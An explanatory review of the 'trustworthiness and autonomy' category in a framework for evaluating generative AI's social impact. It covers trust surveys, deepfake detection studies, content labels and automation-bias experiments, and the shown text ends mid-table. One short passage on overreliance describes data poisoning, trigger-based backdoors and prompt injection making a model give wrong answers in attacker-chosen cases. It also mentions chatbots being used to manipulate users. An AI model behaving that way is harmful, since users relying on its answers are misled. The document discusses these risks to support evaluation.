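# Trustworthiness and autonomy as a social impact category of generative AI

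## The framework and the three parts of the category

"Trustworthiness and autonomy" is one category in a framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Its three parts are trust in media and information, overreliance on outputs, and personal privacy and sense of self. Irene Solaiman, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Zeerak Talat led work on the framework, which first appeared as a preprint in June 2023. The latest version is a book chapter, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2025).

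### Origin and structure

In 2023 there was no official standard for evaluating generative AI's effects on society, or for choosing which effects to evaluate. To move toward one, Solaiman and colleagues brought together thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government for two workshops. The experts sorted possible impacts into categories at the first workshop and considered how to evaluate each category at the second. A session at the 2023 FAccT conference, the main academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, widened the discussion. The group then spent a year reviewing the literature, and revised its text in June 2024.

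The framework defines social impact as the effect of a system on people and communities over any period, with a focus on marginalization and on active harm that can be evaluated. Harm to trust and autonomy is hard to evaluate because good measures are scarce.

The framework has two levels. At the base-system level, an evaluator examines a model and its components, such as the training data, before anyone has chosen an application. The seven categories at this level are disparate performance (working worse for some groups than for others); cultural values and sensitive content; bias, stereotypes and representational harms; privacy and data protection; financial cost; environmental damage; and the labor of preparing data and moderating content. The people-and-society level covers effects that appear only when people use a system. Its five categories are trustworthiness and autonomy; labor and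 creativity; concentration of authority; ecosystem and environment; and inequality, marginalization and violence.

The base-system level is more developed than the people-and-society level. For each base-system category, Solaiman and colleagues describe evaluation methods and their limitations. For the people-and-society categories, they suggest what to evaluate and discuss mitigations, but give no comparable account of the methods' limitations. In their 2024 conclusion, they present only the seven base-system categories as progress toward a standard and concede that the other level has few case studies. They still recommend giving every category equal importance. Anka Reuel and colleagues later reviewed evaluation reports against the framework. Berman and colleagues argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that evaluations built on such lists are inherently limited because impacts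 depend on the application and its context.

Some of the difficulty comes from studying people. Evaluators have to sample a population, word survey questions and work out what people prefer, in societies that social media and earlier AI systems have already changed. They may also need very personal information to find out who is harmed. An evaluation of privacy and autonomy can therefore intrude on both, so Solaiman and colleagues want evaluators to examine how they obtain consent and what that consent covers.

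The 2023 and 2024 texts are versions of one preprint on arXiv, which now marks it as withdrawn. The acknowledgements in the 2024 version already refer to "this chapter". The University of Amsterdam's record of the published chapter lists a date of 18 December 2025, a shorter title than the preprint's, and 32 authors, including Apostol Vassilev, whom the 2024 text only thanked for comments. The printed volume, *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (2026), edited by Engel, Hacker and colleagues, was due in hardback on 25 August 2026.

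### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and autonomy

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a source, system or institution. A source or system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Either can easily change without the other. For example, a chatbot that adopts a more confident tone may gain trust even though its answers are no more accurate than before.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not the person says they trust it. Overreliance means accepting or acting on an output that is wrong. Autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own actions. Engineers also use the word for AI systems that work without supervision, but this category does not include that sense.

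Common definitions blur some of these distinctions. For example, IBM defines reliance as how much a person "trusts (and potentially acts on)" a model's output, in an entry that the website PromptRiskDB republishes from a database of AI risks. This definition combines an attitude with a behaviour, so a study using it could report a change in reliance even if nobody had acted differently. IBM's entry also usefully includes under-reliance, where a person distrusts a model that they should trust. The framework has a heading for overreliance but none for under-reliance, although a patient who ignores a machine's correct warning can also come to harm.

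Most of the category concerns trust and reliance, despite its title. It covers trustworthiness mainly through the flaws of particular systems, and autonomy through the discussion of privacy.

### Trust in media and information

As convincing text, pictures and voices become easy to make, people find it harder to tell human work from machine work and verified information from misinformation. Solaiman and colleagues expect this to threaten trust in media and in what people see and hear for themselves. The seriousness of the risk depends on the use, which may range from impersonation for spam to an organised disinformation campaign.

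People are more likely to believe a false statement when they have seen it before, for example because several people in their network have shared it. Generative AI makes false content cheap to produce, so it could do damage through volume even if no single item were especially persuasive. The framework lists consequences already seen with earlier misinformation: people tried dangerous treatments for COVID-19, false stories incited violence, and people lost trust in mainstream news.

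This heading covers two different harms, believing fabricated reports and ceasing to believe accurate ones after seeing many fabrications. A survey showing that trust in news has fallen is not enough to judge whether things have got worse, since lower trust is the right response to a source that has become less reliable. An evaluator also needs to know how trustworthy the source is, and the framework contains no method for combining the two measurements.

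For evaluation, the 2023 text relies on surveys. It suggests asking people about:

- trust in AI systems to produce factual information
- trust in the researchers, developers and organisations behind those systems
- trust in measures for mitigation and detection
- trust in the media overall and in how it reaches people
- trust in particular kinds of information, such as information about democratic and policy institutions

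All of these are attitudes, and measuring them would not show whether a respondent checks a source before sharing it or can spot a synthetic photograph. Solaiman and colleagues do acknowledge a problem in measuring the false content itself. They note that researchers do not universally agree on what counts as misinformation, and that those who study interventions mostly work separately from one another.

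The mitigations are technical and legal. Platforms can prompt people to think about accuracy before they share a post, or let crowds of users check facts. Investigators can use digital forensics to identify AI-generated material, though detection tools become less accurate as generative systems become more powerful. Text watermarks, hidden patterns that mark writing as machine-made, were still brittle in 2023.

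The framework cites labels on AI-generated content under the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the framework's first version appeared. It also cites US state laws against non-consensual deepfake pornography and deepfakes that interfere with elections. Policymakers and developers could also ban the uses in which false output would be most dangerous. Most of these measures act on content or on sharing, and whether they restore trust has to be tested separately. Researchers have since run controlled tests of content labels.

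In the June 2024 revision, Solaiman and colleagues added a list of system limitations that affect trust. This part of the category had previously dealt almost entirely with the public's attitudes. Because limitations are facts about the system, the list brings in trustworthiness as well, and evaluators can compare the public's attitudes with those facts.

### Overreliance on outputs

Researchers studied people's overreliance on automation long before chatbots existed. Solaiman and colleagues argue that the problem extends to AI-generated content in new and important ways. People tend to overestimate such content, particularly when it looks authoritative or they are short of time. Organisations want to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to analyse information despite the models' persistent flaws, so one model's errors can spread to many reports and decisions.

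The framework gives two further reasons for concern. One is anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in a machine, which may encourage unjustified trust and reliance. The other is security. An attacker can poison training data, plant a backdoor that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears, or hide instructions in material that the model reads (prompt injection). Each can make a model give inaccurate information in specific cases. A user's good experience with the system is then poor evidence that its other answers are accurate, because the attack may affect only the cases the attacker chose.

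The suggestions on what to evaluate are loose. According to the 2023 text, a chatbot's conversational interface can evoke trust and other strong emotions even in people who understand the technology's limits. If that is right, telling users about the limits will not be enough to protect them. Another risk it describes is that someone could use a trusted chatbot to manipulate people, steering them toward particular products or even self-harm. For systems that write software, inaccurate output can cancel the expected benefit, and evaluators can examine the code for bugs and other hazards.

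An evaluator will not find a measure of overreliance there. One candidate is to give people a task with a system that is sometimes wrong and count how often they accept its wrong answers. Bugs in generated code are evidence about the system, but they are evidence of overreliance only if a programmer accepts them, and checking the code alone cannot show that.

The 2024 text names automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. In a passage that PromptRiskDB reproduces, Anwar and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the user does not check whether an answer is valid, and errors of commission, where the user believes an answer and acts on it even though it contradicts what they already know. A reminder to check might reduce errors of omission but do little for someone who trusts the machine over their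 own knowledge. Anwar and colleagues see particular danger where users lack the expertise to scrutinise an answer, because a language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong one.

Solaiman and colleagues say that few protections exist. They list vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and databases of AI incidents. They also cite the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which would ban practices likely to cause physical or psychological harm by manipulating people through subliminal techniques or by exploiting vulnerable groups such as children. These measures address defective systems and abusive operators, but they do little in the ordinary case, where an honest company offers a fairly good system and a hurried user trusts an output that is wrong.

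### Personal privacy and sense of self

Solaiman and colleagues explain autonomy only in this part of the category. Their 2023 text links it to privacy: "to have privacy is to have control over information related to oneself." They observe that privacy can protect both powerful and vulnerable people, and that cultures and social classes have understood it differently through history. A violation occurs when others share, see or experience something outside the sphere to which a person consented. It can be distinct from harm, as when someone reads a stranger's medical record and does nothing with it.

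In June 2024 the account moved from control over information to self-governance. Under the earlier account, an evaluator would look for information that its owner no longer controlled. Self-governance is broader and closer to the usual sense of autonomy. It can include a person whose data never leaked but who now acts differently because a system is always collecting it. The revision ties privacy more closely to autonomy, but it does not extend the explanation of autonomy to overreliance, where it might seem most needed. A person who accepts a machine's judgement by habit has arguably given up some self-government without losing any privacy.

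Neither version defines "sense of self". The phrase appears in the heading, and the closest thing to an explanation is a remark about self-determination and establishing how an individual wants to interact with technology. The phrase could refer, for example, to a person's public image, which a stranger can damage with a synthetic video, or to how people see themselves after months of conversation with a chatbot. These readings would require different studies, and an evaluator following the framework would have to choose between them without guidance.

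The effects to evaluate are fairly concrete but hard to count. A person may lose an opportunity or have their reputation damaged. They may also lose respect or influence among the people around them, as power shifts toward whoever holds the information. Their expectations of privacy and autonomy may change. The type of information, such as medical information, also matters.

The base-system category "Privacy and Data Protection" covers the technical side of the same problem. Evaluators ask whether developers collected training data lawfully and with consent, whether they pass user data to third parties such as annotation companies, and whether a model has memorized training examples. Models have reproduced phone numbers, addresses and private medical records. Solaiman and colleagues add that a robust evaluation will often require an audit of the whole process and its governance, because tests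 of the model alone miss so much.

The base-system category covers tests for leakage, and the people-and-society category covers what a violation does to a person. If a model prints someone's home address, a memorization test can record the leak without any knowledge of who lives there. Only a study of people could establish whether the resident gets unwanted visitors, moves house or stops posting online. Passing every memorization test doesn't rule out privacy harm either, because the model may still run inside a product that collects intimate conversations.

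In the framework, mitigation starts with deciding who is responsible for an individual's privacy, given that people differ widely in technical knowledge. Careful individual behaviour must be combined with technical protection and policy. Technical methods cannot guarantee full protection, and regulation has loopholes that have let companies keep tracking people who opted out. Opt-in systems, which collect nothing until a person agrees, would protect people better, but firms have an economic incentive to avoid them. Solaiman and colleagues recommend better global rules on collecting training data and simpler privacy controls, such as a standard format for websites' permission requests. They also mention a right of refusal, which fits their interest in self-determination more closely than any of the technical measures.

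### How the MIT AI Risk Repository divides the same ground

The framework's grouping is one of many possible. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 777 risks from 43 existing classifications, including the 2023 version of the framework. They did this partly because the same word, such as "privacy", means different things in different schemes. They sorted the risks into one existing classification and changed its categories until the risks fitted, ending with seven domains and 23 subdomains. The current online version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, has more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, with 24 subdomains.

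No domain in the repository corresponds to "trustworthiness and autonomy". Going by the subdomain definitions, the category's contents belong mainly to three domains: misinformation, privacy and security, and human-computer interaction. Slattery and colleagues reported the percentages below in 2024.

| MIT domain | Subdomain | Nearest part of the framework's category | Documents covering it | Share of all risks |
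|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Trust in media and information | 39% | 5% |
| Misinformation | Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Trust in media and information | 12% | 1% |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy | Personal privacy and sense of self | 61% | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance on outputs | 24% | 5% |
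| Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Overreliance on outputs; personal privacy and sense of self | 27% | 4% |

Trust in media fits the repository's domains least well. The misinformation domain covers false content that systems produce by accident, while deliberate disinformation and impersonation fall under a separate domain for malicious actors. Solaiman's group treats accidental and deliberate cases together, which makes sense if the question is what happens to public trust, since a reader may not know or care why a story was false. Loss of trust itself has only a small place in the repository. It is mentioned as a possible result of mass-produced misinformation in the subdomain on the polluted information ecosystem, which accounts for about one risk in a hundred.

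The repository and the framework differ in another way on privacy. The repository puts leaks of personal data, inferences of private facts, and consequences such as identity theft in one subdomain, while the framework splits them between its two levels. A single subdomain is easier to search, but it also makes it easier for evaluators to treat a leakage test as sufficient, and they can then overlook the effects on the person whose data leaked.

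The two schemes differ most on autonomy. Solaiman's group explains it only under privacy, while the repository includes it in its definitions of false information, overreliance and lost human agency, but not privacy. The agency subdomain covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, or who have less control because of AI decisions, and who may come to feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life. This is probably the closest the repository comes to a "sense of self".

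The line between overreliance and lost autonomy can be thin. The IBM definition and the passage by Anwar and colleagues are both coded as overreliance and unsafe use. The entry in PromptRiskDB's *Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy* is coded as loss of human agency and autonomy, despite its title. It describes people who trust a system's suggestions out of habit and exercise too little agency, and it says that less confident users and users in emotional distress are more prone to trusting too much. The harm in the IBM entry is accepting an answer that is probably wrong, whereas a habit of deferring to the machine could reduce a person's autonomy even if every answer were right.

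## Surveys of trust and privacy concern

Solaiman and colleagues mainly recommend surveys for measuring trust, with separate questions about each object of trust, from the output of AI systems to the media overall. One person might trust a chatbot's facts, refuse to trust the company that runs it with their messages, and doubt that any detector can spot a fake photograph. A single question about "trust in AI" would not give a regulator enough detail to decide what to fix. For synthetic audio, Solaiman and colleagues add trust in the person whose voice someone has copied, or in the institution that person represents. For example, a bank could lose its customers' trust after someone fakes a call from one of its employees.

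They also suggest repeatedly surveying consumers in several countries about how well they understand generative systems, how satisfied they are and how far they trust the output. Trust changes as systems become part of daily life, so a single survey soon goes out of date and can't show whether trust is rising or falling. Trust levels also differ so much between countries that a result from one is a poor guide to another.

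### How "trust" becomes a number

Trust has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct a measure of it. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four levels, adapted from a 2001 scheme by Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is the range of things people mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition and the variables (indicators) that will represent it. Measurement instruments are the questions, scales and scoring rules, and measurements are the resulting numbers. Separating the levels lets people who know nothing about questionnaire design debate what "trust" should mean before anyone writes a question.

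*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne conducted it online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but the researchers ran it independently.

1. The background concept is everything that trust in AI might mean, such as believing its answers, feeling comfortable about giving it data, or having faith in its maker.
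2. For the systematized concept, Gillespie and colleagues chose "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system" because one expects it to work well. Their two indicators are willingness to rely on the system's output and willingness to share information with it.
3. As the instrument, they randomly gave each respondent one of four uses of AI, with a short description, and asked how willing the person was to trust it. The uses were generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, and AI in general. Answers ran in seven steps from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and the scoring rule counted everything from "somewhat willing" upward as trust.
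4. The measurement for generative AI was 44% willing to trust it, 37% unwilling and 19% neither. Across all four uses, 46% were willing, 35% unwilling and 19% neither.

Wallach and colleagues then want researchers to check the result for seven kinds of validity. The scoring rule is an easy place to start. Gillespie and colleagues report that 54% of people are "wary" of trusting AI, which combines the 35% who were unwilling to trust it with the 19% who were neutral. They could have used the same answers to report that 65% were not unwilling. The average answer for generative AI was very close to the midpoint of the scale, so either figure makes respondents sound more decided than they were.

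The two indicators also differ. In healthcare, 57% of respondents would share information with an AI system but only 48% would rely on its output, and the published trust figure of 52% lies between them. For a hospital that wants to know whether patients would accept a machine's diagnosis, the relevant figure is 48%.

Another check is whether the measure of trust is distinct from measures of related attitudes. While 58% of respondents rated AI systems as trustworthy, only 46% were willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues explain that trusting a system exposes a person to risk, while judging its trustworthiness does not. But the two sets of answers correlate at 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so both may partly reflect the same general feeling about AI.

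It is hardest to check whether stated trust predicts behaviour. This survey measures "reliance" as a stated willingness to rely on AI, which differs from what people report doing at work. Employees' trust in AI at work was about as low as the public's, yet two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. That figure is also self-reported, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

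### Results for each object of trust

Two other surveys cover some of the remaining objects. Pew Research Center (2026) polled 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences internationally every year. Its Digital News Report 2026 includes a figure for trust in AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

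| Object of trust | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ability of AI systems | 65% see them as accurate, reliable and helpful | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Safety and ethics of AI systems | 52% see them as safe and ethically sound | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Big technology companies | 64% have at least moderate confidence in advanced economies, 84% in emerging ones | Gillespie and colleagues |
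| US companies developing and using AI | 59% have little or no confidence | Pew Research Center |
| US government as regulator of AI | 67% have little or no confidence | Pew Research Center |
| Own ability to identify AI-generated misinformation | 47% are confident | Gillespie and colleagues |
| AI-generated news | 44% of active users trust it | The Decoder |

Country differences are large. In Nigeria 79% of people were willing to trust AI systems, against 25% to 28% in Finland and Japan.

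The figure for AI-generated news probably overstates how much people trust chatbots, because many people who distrust them never become users. In a Pew survey, 45% of Americans who do not use chatbots said that distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason. The share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news each week is also still small, though it rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's surveys.

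There is less evidence on detection and mitigation. Gillespie and colleagues found that 86% of respondents want news and social media companies to make sure people can recognise AI-generated content, and 88% want laws against the spread of AI-generated misinformation. These answers show demand for such measures, but not whether people would believe a label on AI-generated content.

How attitudes to AI vary with age depends on what people are asked about. Younger people in the 47-country survey were more willing than older people to trust AI systems. In the United States, however, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The surveys cover different populations, but the findings are compatible because a person can trust an AI tool and still dislike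 what it may do to society.

### Changes since 2022

Gillespie's team had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the 2024 survey, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw them as trustworthy from 63% to 56%. The share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most steeply in Japan, from 43% to 21%. Over the same period, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

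Gillespie and colleagues think people have become more careful because they have experienced AI's limitations, including hallucinations (false output stated as fact). That is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. As they note, the two waves used independent samples, so the results cannot show whether the people who took up AI are the ones who lost trust in it. Within the 2024 survey, those who used AI more also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.48. This correlation is compatible with the fall in trust between waves if frequent users started out more trusting and then became warier along with everyone else, but only a study that follows the same people could show whether that happened.

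The meaning of "AI" may also have changed between the waves. When Pew asked Americans in 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, an answer few people would have given before ChatGPT. The descriptions Gillespie and colleagues gave their respondents reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Pew's US figures show no comparable decline, though they measure something different. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%. The equivalent figure for the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. Confidence in companies did not rise even though chatbot use grew from 33% to 49%. The real growth in use was probably somewhat larger, because Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one, and the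 older wording includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

### Concern about privacy

Pew also asked whether the increased use of AI would make people's personal information more or less secure. Of the adults surveyed, 71% said less secure, 3% said more secure, 10% expected little difference, and 16% were unsure.

Many people who worry about the security of their information use chatbots anyway. If 49% of adults use chatbots and only 29% did not expect their information to become less secure, then at least 20% of adults must both use chatbots and expect less security. That is about two in five users, and the true share is likely higher. Some of what users type is intimate. Among all adults, 20% get medical advice from chatbots and 10% use them for emotional support. Privacy concern does seem to deter some other people from using chatbots. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest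 as a major reason, 54% gave worry about how their personal information would be used, and 45% cited accuracy.

In the 47-country survey, 82% of respondents were at least moderately concerned about "loss of privacy or intellectual property". The item combines two losses, so it does not separate concern about privacy from concern about intellectual property. Among respondents with experience of the AI use they were asked about, 41% said they had experienced or observed such a loss.

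Both surveys fit the framework's earlier account of privacy as control over one's information better than its later account, which links privacy to self-governance. A person might trust a company to protect every conversation from thieves and still avoid asking its chatbot about a drinking problem, because the company itself will have a record. Measuring that effect would require asking people what they have held back from typing. The closest result concerns control, with 86% saying they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people had the right to opt out of having their data used.

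### Whether generative AI has lowered trust in news

Solaiman and colleagues link lost trust in mainstream news to both earlier misinformation and AI-generated misinformation, so a fall in trust after 2022 would not be enough to show that generative AI contributed. Researchers would have to show that trust fell faster than it would have without generative AI.

Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people agreed with a statement that began "I find it hard to trust information online" and gave as the reason that they could not tell whether content was real or AI-generated. They take this as a sign that AI-generated misinformation is eroding trust in online content. The wording does not support a conclusion that strong, because it combines the attitude with a cause. Respondents who distrust online information because of political bias or advertising cannot agree with only the first part.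 The statement also covers everything online, from national newspapers to anonymous posts, and the published result has no earlier wave for comparison.

The Reuters Institute's 44% is also inconclusive because it measures trust in news that AI produces, and people who distrust a chatbot's news might go back to a newspaper and value it more. In Pew's survey, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots help how informed they are and 10% said that they hurt, although people who believe a false story are unlikely to know that they have been misinformed.

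These surveys therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that generative AI lowers trust in news. A better test would ask the same question about the same named outlets repeatedly, starting several years before ChatGPT's release. It would also compare people who had seen a lot of AI-generated content with similar people who had seen little. Even then, an election or a scandal at a broadcaster could change trust during the same period.

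### Justified and harmful distrust

If a survey showed that generative AI had lowered trust, whether that was bad would depend on which sources people had stopped trusting. Imagine a reliable newspaper and a website that publishes fabricated stories, each trusted by 60% of readers. After a year of publicity about fakes, trust in the website falls to 40% and trust in the newspaper stays at 60%. Average trust has fallen to 50%, but readers are better at telling the two apart. If trust in both had fallen to 50% instead, readers would be no better at telling them apart, and the newspaper would have lost trust for no good reason. A survey question about "the media" or "information online" would give the same result in both cases.

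Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of the factors associated with trust in AI. The strongest predictor by far was a combination of believing that current safeguards are adequate and having confidence in the institutions that use AI. Its standardized coefficient was 0.62, meaning that people one standard deviation higher on this factor were about 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. The coefficient was 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. Yet 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. The model shows only associations, and some people may simply answer every question favourably. Still, much of the trust in AI seems to go with a belief in protections that most people could not name, so Nigeria's 79% is not necessarily better than Finland's figure.

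Surveys of trust in chatbots do not measure accuracy, but audits of chatbots' answers about news can. Among active users, 44% trust AI-generated news, and that share may be too high if chatbots get the news wrong often enough.

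## Controlled experiments on deception, reliance and sense of self

Surveys can track how much people trust AI or the news, but they cannot easily show why that trust changes. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, so any sizeable difference between the groups probably comes from the conditions.

### Recognising synthetic media

The framework's claims about deception draw on three early findings. According to Solaiman and colleagues, misinformation from a language model was harder to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning, which suggests that its style was more deceptive. Systems at the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could also write more compelling disinformation. Finally, detection software often flagged the writing of non-native speakers as machine-made, so a student could be accused of cheating because of an unusual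 turn of phrase.

A later experiment, *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), found less of an advantage for AI. Participants rated how much they trusted fake news articles about climate, gender and vaccines, some written by people and some by AI. They trusted both kinds equally, except that they trusted anti-vaccine articles more when AI had written them. Every article was fake, so the experiment did not test whether readers could tell false news from true. The framework's concern about the volume of cheap false content still applies if AI articles are only as persuasive as human ones.

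People are also poor at recognising synthetic material when asked to look for it. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers 30 studies. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. The other 13 had only 336 participants in total and reported accuracy from 54% to 78%. In one of the studies, people warned that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who were not warned. Experiments in which participants know to look for fakes may therefore overstate how often people notice them in a feed.

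In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge whether video clips were real or AI-generated. Average accuracy was 60%. Participants did best on still images that AI had animated (79%) and worst on clips that AI had made from a written description (43%). Accuracy was 49% for real footage that AI had extended beyond its original frame.

Participants judged real clips to be real 64% of the time and text-to-video clips to be real 57% of the time, a gap of only seven percentage points. They dismissed real footage as fake in the other 36% of cases. Outside the laboratory, that mistake could mean ignoring genuine evidence of a crime or a disaster.

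AI voices may be even harder to identify. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each heard 16 recordings of scam calls and correctly judged whether the speaker was human or AI 37.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so few recordings, a handful of misleading ones could have pulled the score below chance. A separate measure of how well the listeners could tell the voices apart, which corrects for a tendency to answer "human", was about zero. Around 41% of the participants had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes, and they did hardly better, averaging 9.6 wrong answers out of 16.

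### Awareness of fakes and the value of a trusted newspaper

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who discover how good fakes have become give up on news or turn to the outlets they trust most. The participants were 17,199 readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily, and 94% of them were subscribers. In February and March 2025, they took one of two picture quizzes. The treatment group tried to spot AI-generated images in three pairs of pictures, while the control group tried to name the countries where real photographs came from.

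The treatment group got 28% of its answers right, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The control group got 88% right. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets and platforms by 0.05. Campante and colleagues had estimated the fall in trust at 0.1 in their 2025 working paper. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only about 0.02 points, from 2.91 out of a maximum of 3.

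Readers' behaviour moved in the opposite direction. Daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% over the next three days, though the effect faded within a few weeks. After five months, subscriber retention was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the treatment group. Because few subscribers cancel in that time, this meant about a third fewer cancellations. The amount readers said they would pay for news did not change, even though their behaviour suggested that they valued the newspaper more.

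Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each outlet sends a noisy signal of the truth and readers prefer less noise. Generative AI adds noise Δ to every outlet, but a trustworthy newsroom can filter some of it out, so its noise rises by only αΔ, with α between 0 and 1. For example, if the newspaper starts with noise of 1, a social media feed starts with noise of 3, Δ is 2 and α is 0.25, then the newspaper's noise rises to 1.5 and the feed's to 5. Readers now have reason to trust the newspaper slightly less, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 2 to 3.5.

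The trust ratings fit this explanation less well than the subscription records do. If readers had reasoned this way, their trust in social media should have fallen more than their trust in the newspaper, but the two fell by similar amounts relative to the usual spread of answers. However, trust in TikTok was already so low, at 0.26 out of 3, that it had little room to fall.

The participants were mostly loyal readers, and the quiz made them aware of fakes without showing them a false news story. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust, so the change in attitudes may not last. The AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes a much larger trial in autumn 2025, with about 150,000 subscribers of a German news outlet.

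### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels could save people from having to guess whether content is AI-generated, but much depends on the wording. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews several experiments on this. Epstein and colleagues found that participants correctly associated the label "AI Generated" with machine-made content, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Gamage and colleagues found that every label design they tested convinced people that the content was AI-generated or edited, although people trusted some designs more than others. Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels only on images that were both AI-generated and misleading, so their results cannot show how labeling affects people's perceptions of harmless AI illustrations, or of misleading photographs that have no label because a person took them.

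Readers seem to treat a label about where content came from as information about its accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults, who rated texts as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. The effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced texts, and the label had little influence beyond perceived accuracy. Earlier experiments found the same drop for identical content. Labels could therefore make people doubt accurate text from AI and trust unlabelled falsehoods more by comparison.

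EU law now requires some labels. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). They divide the work between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them:

- Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content.
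- Deployers must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that had no human review or editorial control.

Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, so all of these duties now apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *You talkin to me* by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

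The label experiments are relevant mainly to the deployers' duty. Machine-readable marks help software detect AI content, but readers will not notice them unless a platform turns them into a visible notice. A newspaper does not have to label an AI-written article on public affairs if an editor has reviewed it, and Article 50 does not cover a false story written by a person. Readers would therefore be mistaken to treat the absence of a label as a sign of accuracy.

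### How to measure overreliance

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If a user accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, overreliance is 15/20, or 75%. If the user also rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. Researchers need both figures, because a user who rejected every answer would have no overreliance but would get no benefit from the system.

The choice of denominator greatly affects the result. Dividing the 15 accepted errors by all 100 answers would give 15%, and the same user would look fairly careful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, also divides by all assessments. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement of whether the figure was above 25% only 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning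 a correct judgement in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 out of 560. But an expert can make this error only when the expert starts out right and the AI is wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher than 7% unless all 560 were of that kind.

For text systems, Solaiman and colleagues instead propose checking whether a language model refuses to answer questions that contain a false premise or a concept that does not exist. An evaluator might ask a chatbot to explain the treaty that ended an imaginary war, and count how often it invents one. This test measures the model's behavior, not the user's reliance on it. In the example above, it would help to establish that the system makes 20 mistakes but could not show whether the user accepts 15 of them or none. A better score means fewer opportunities for overreliance, but users might respond by checking less.

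### Faulty advice to physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

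| Outcome | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

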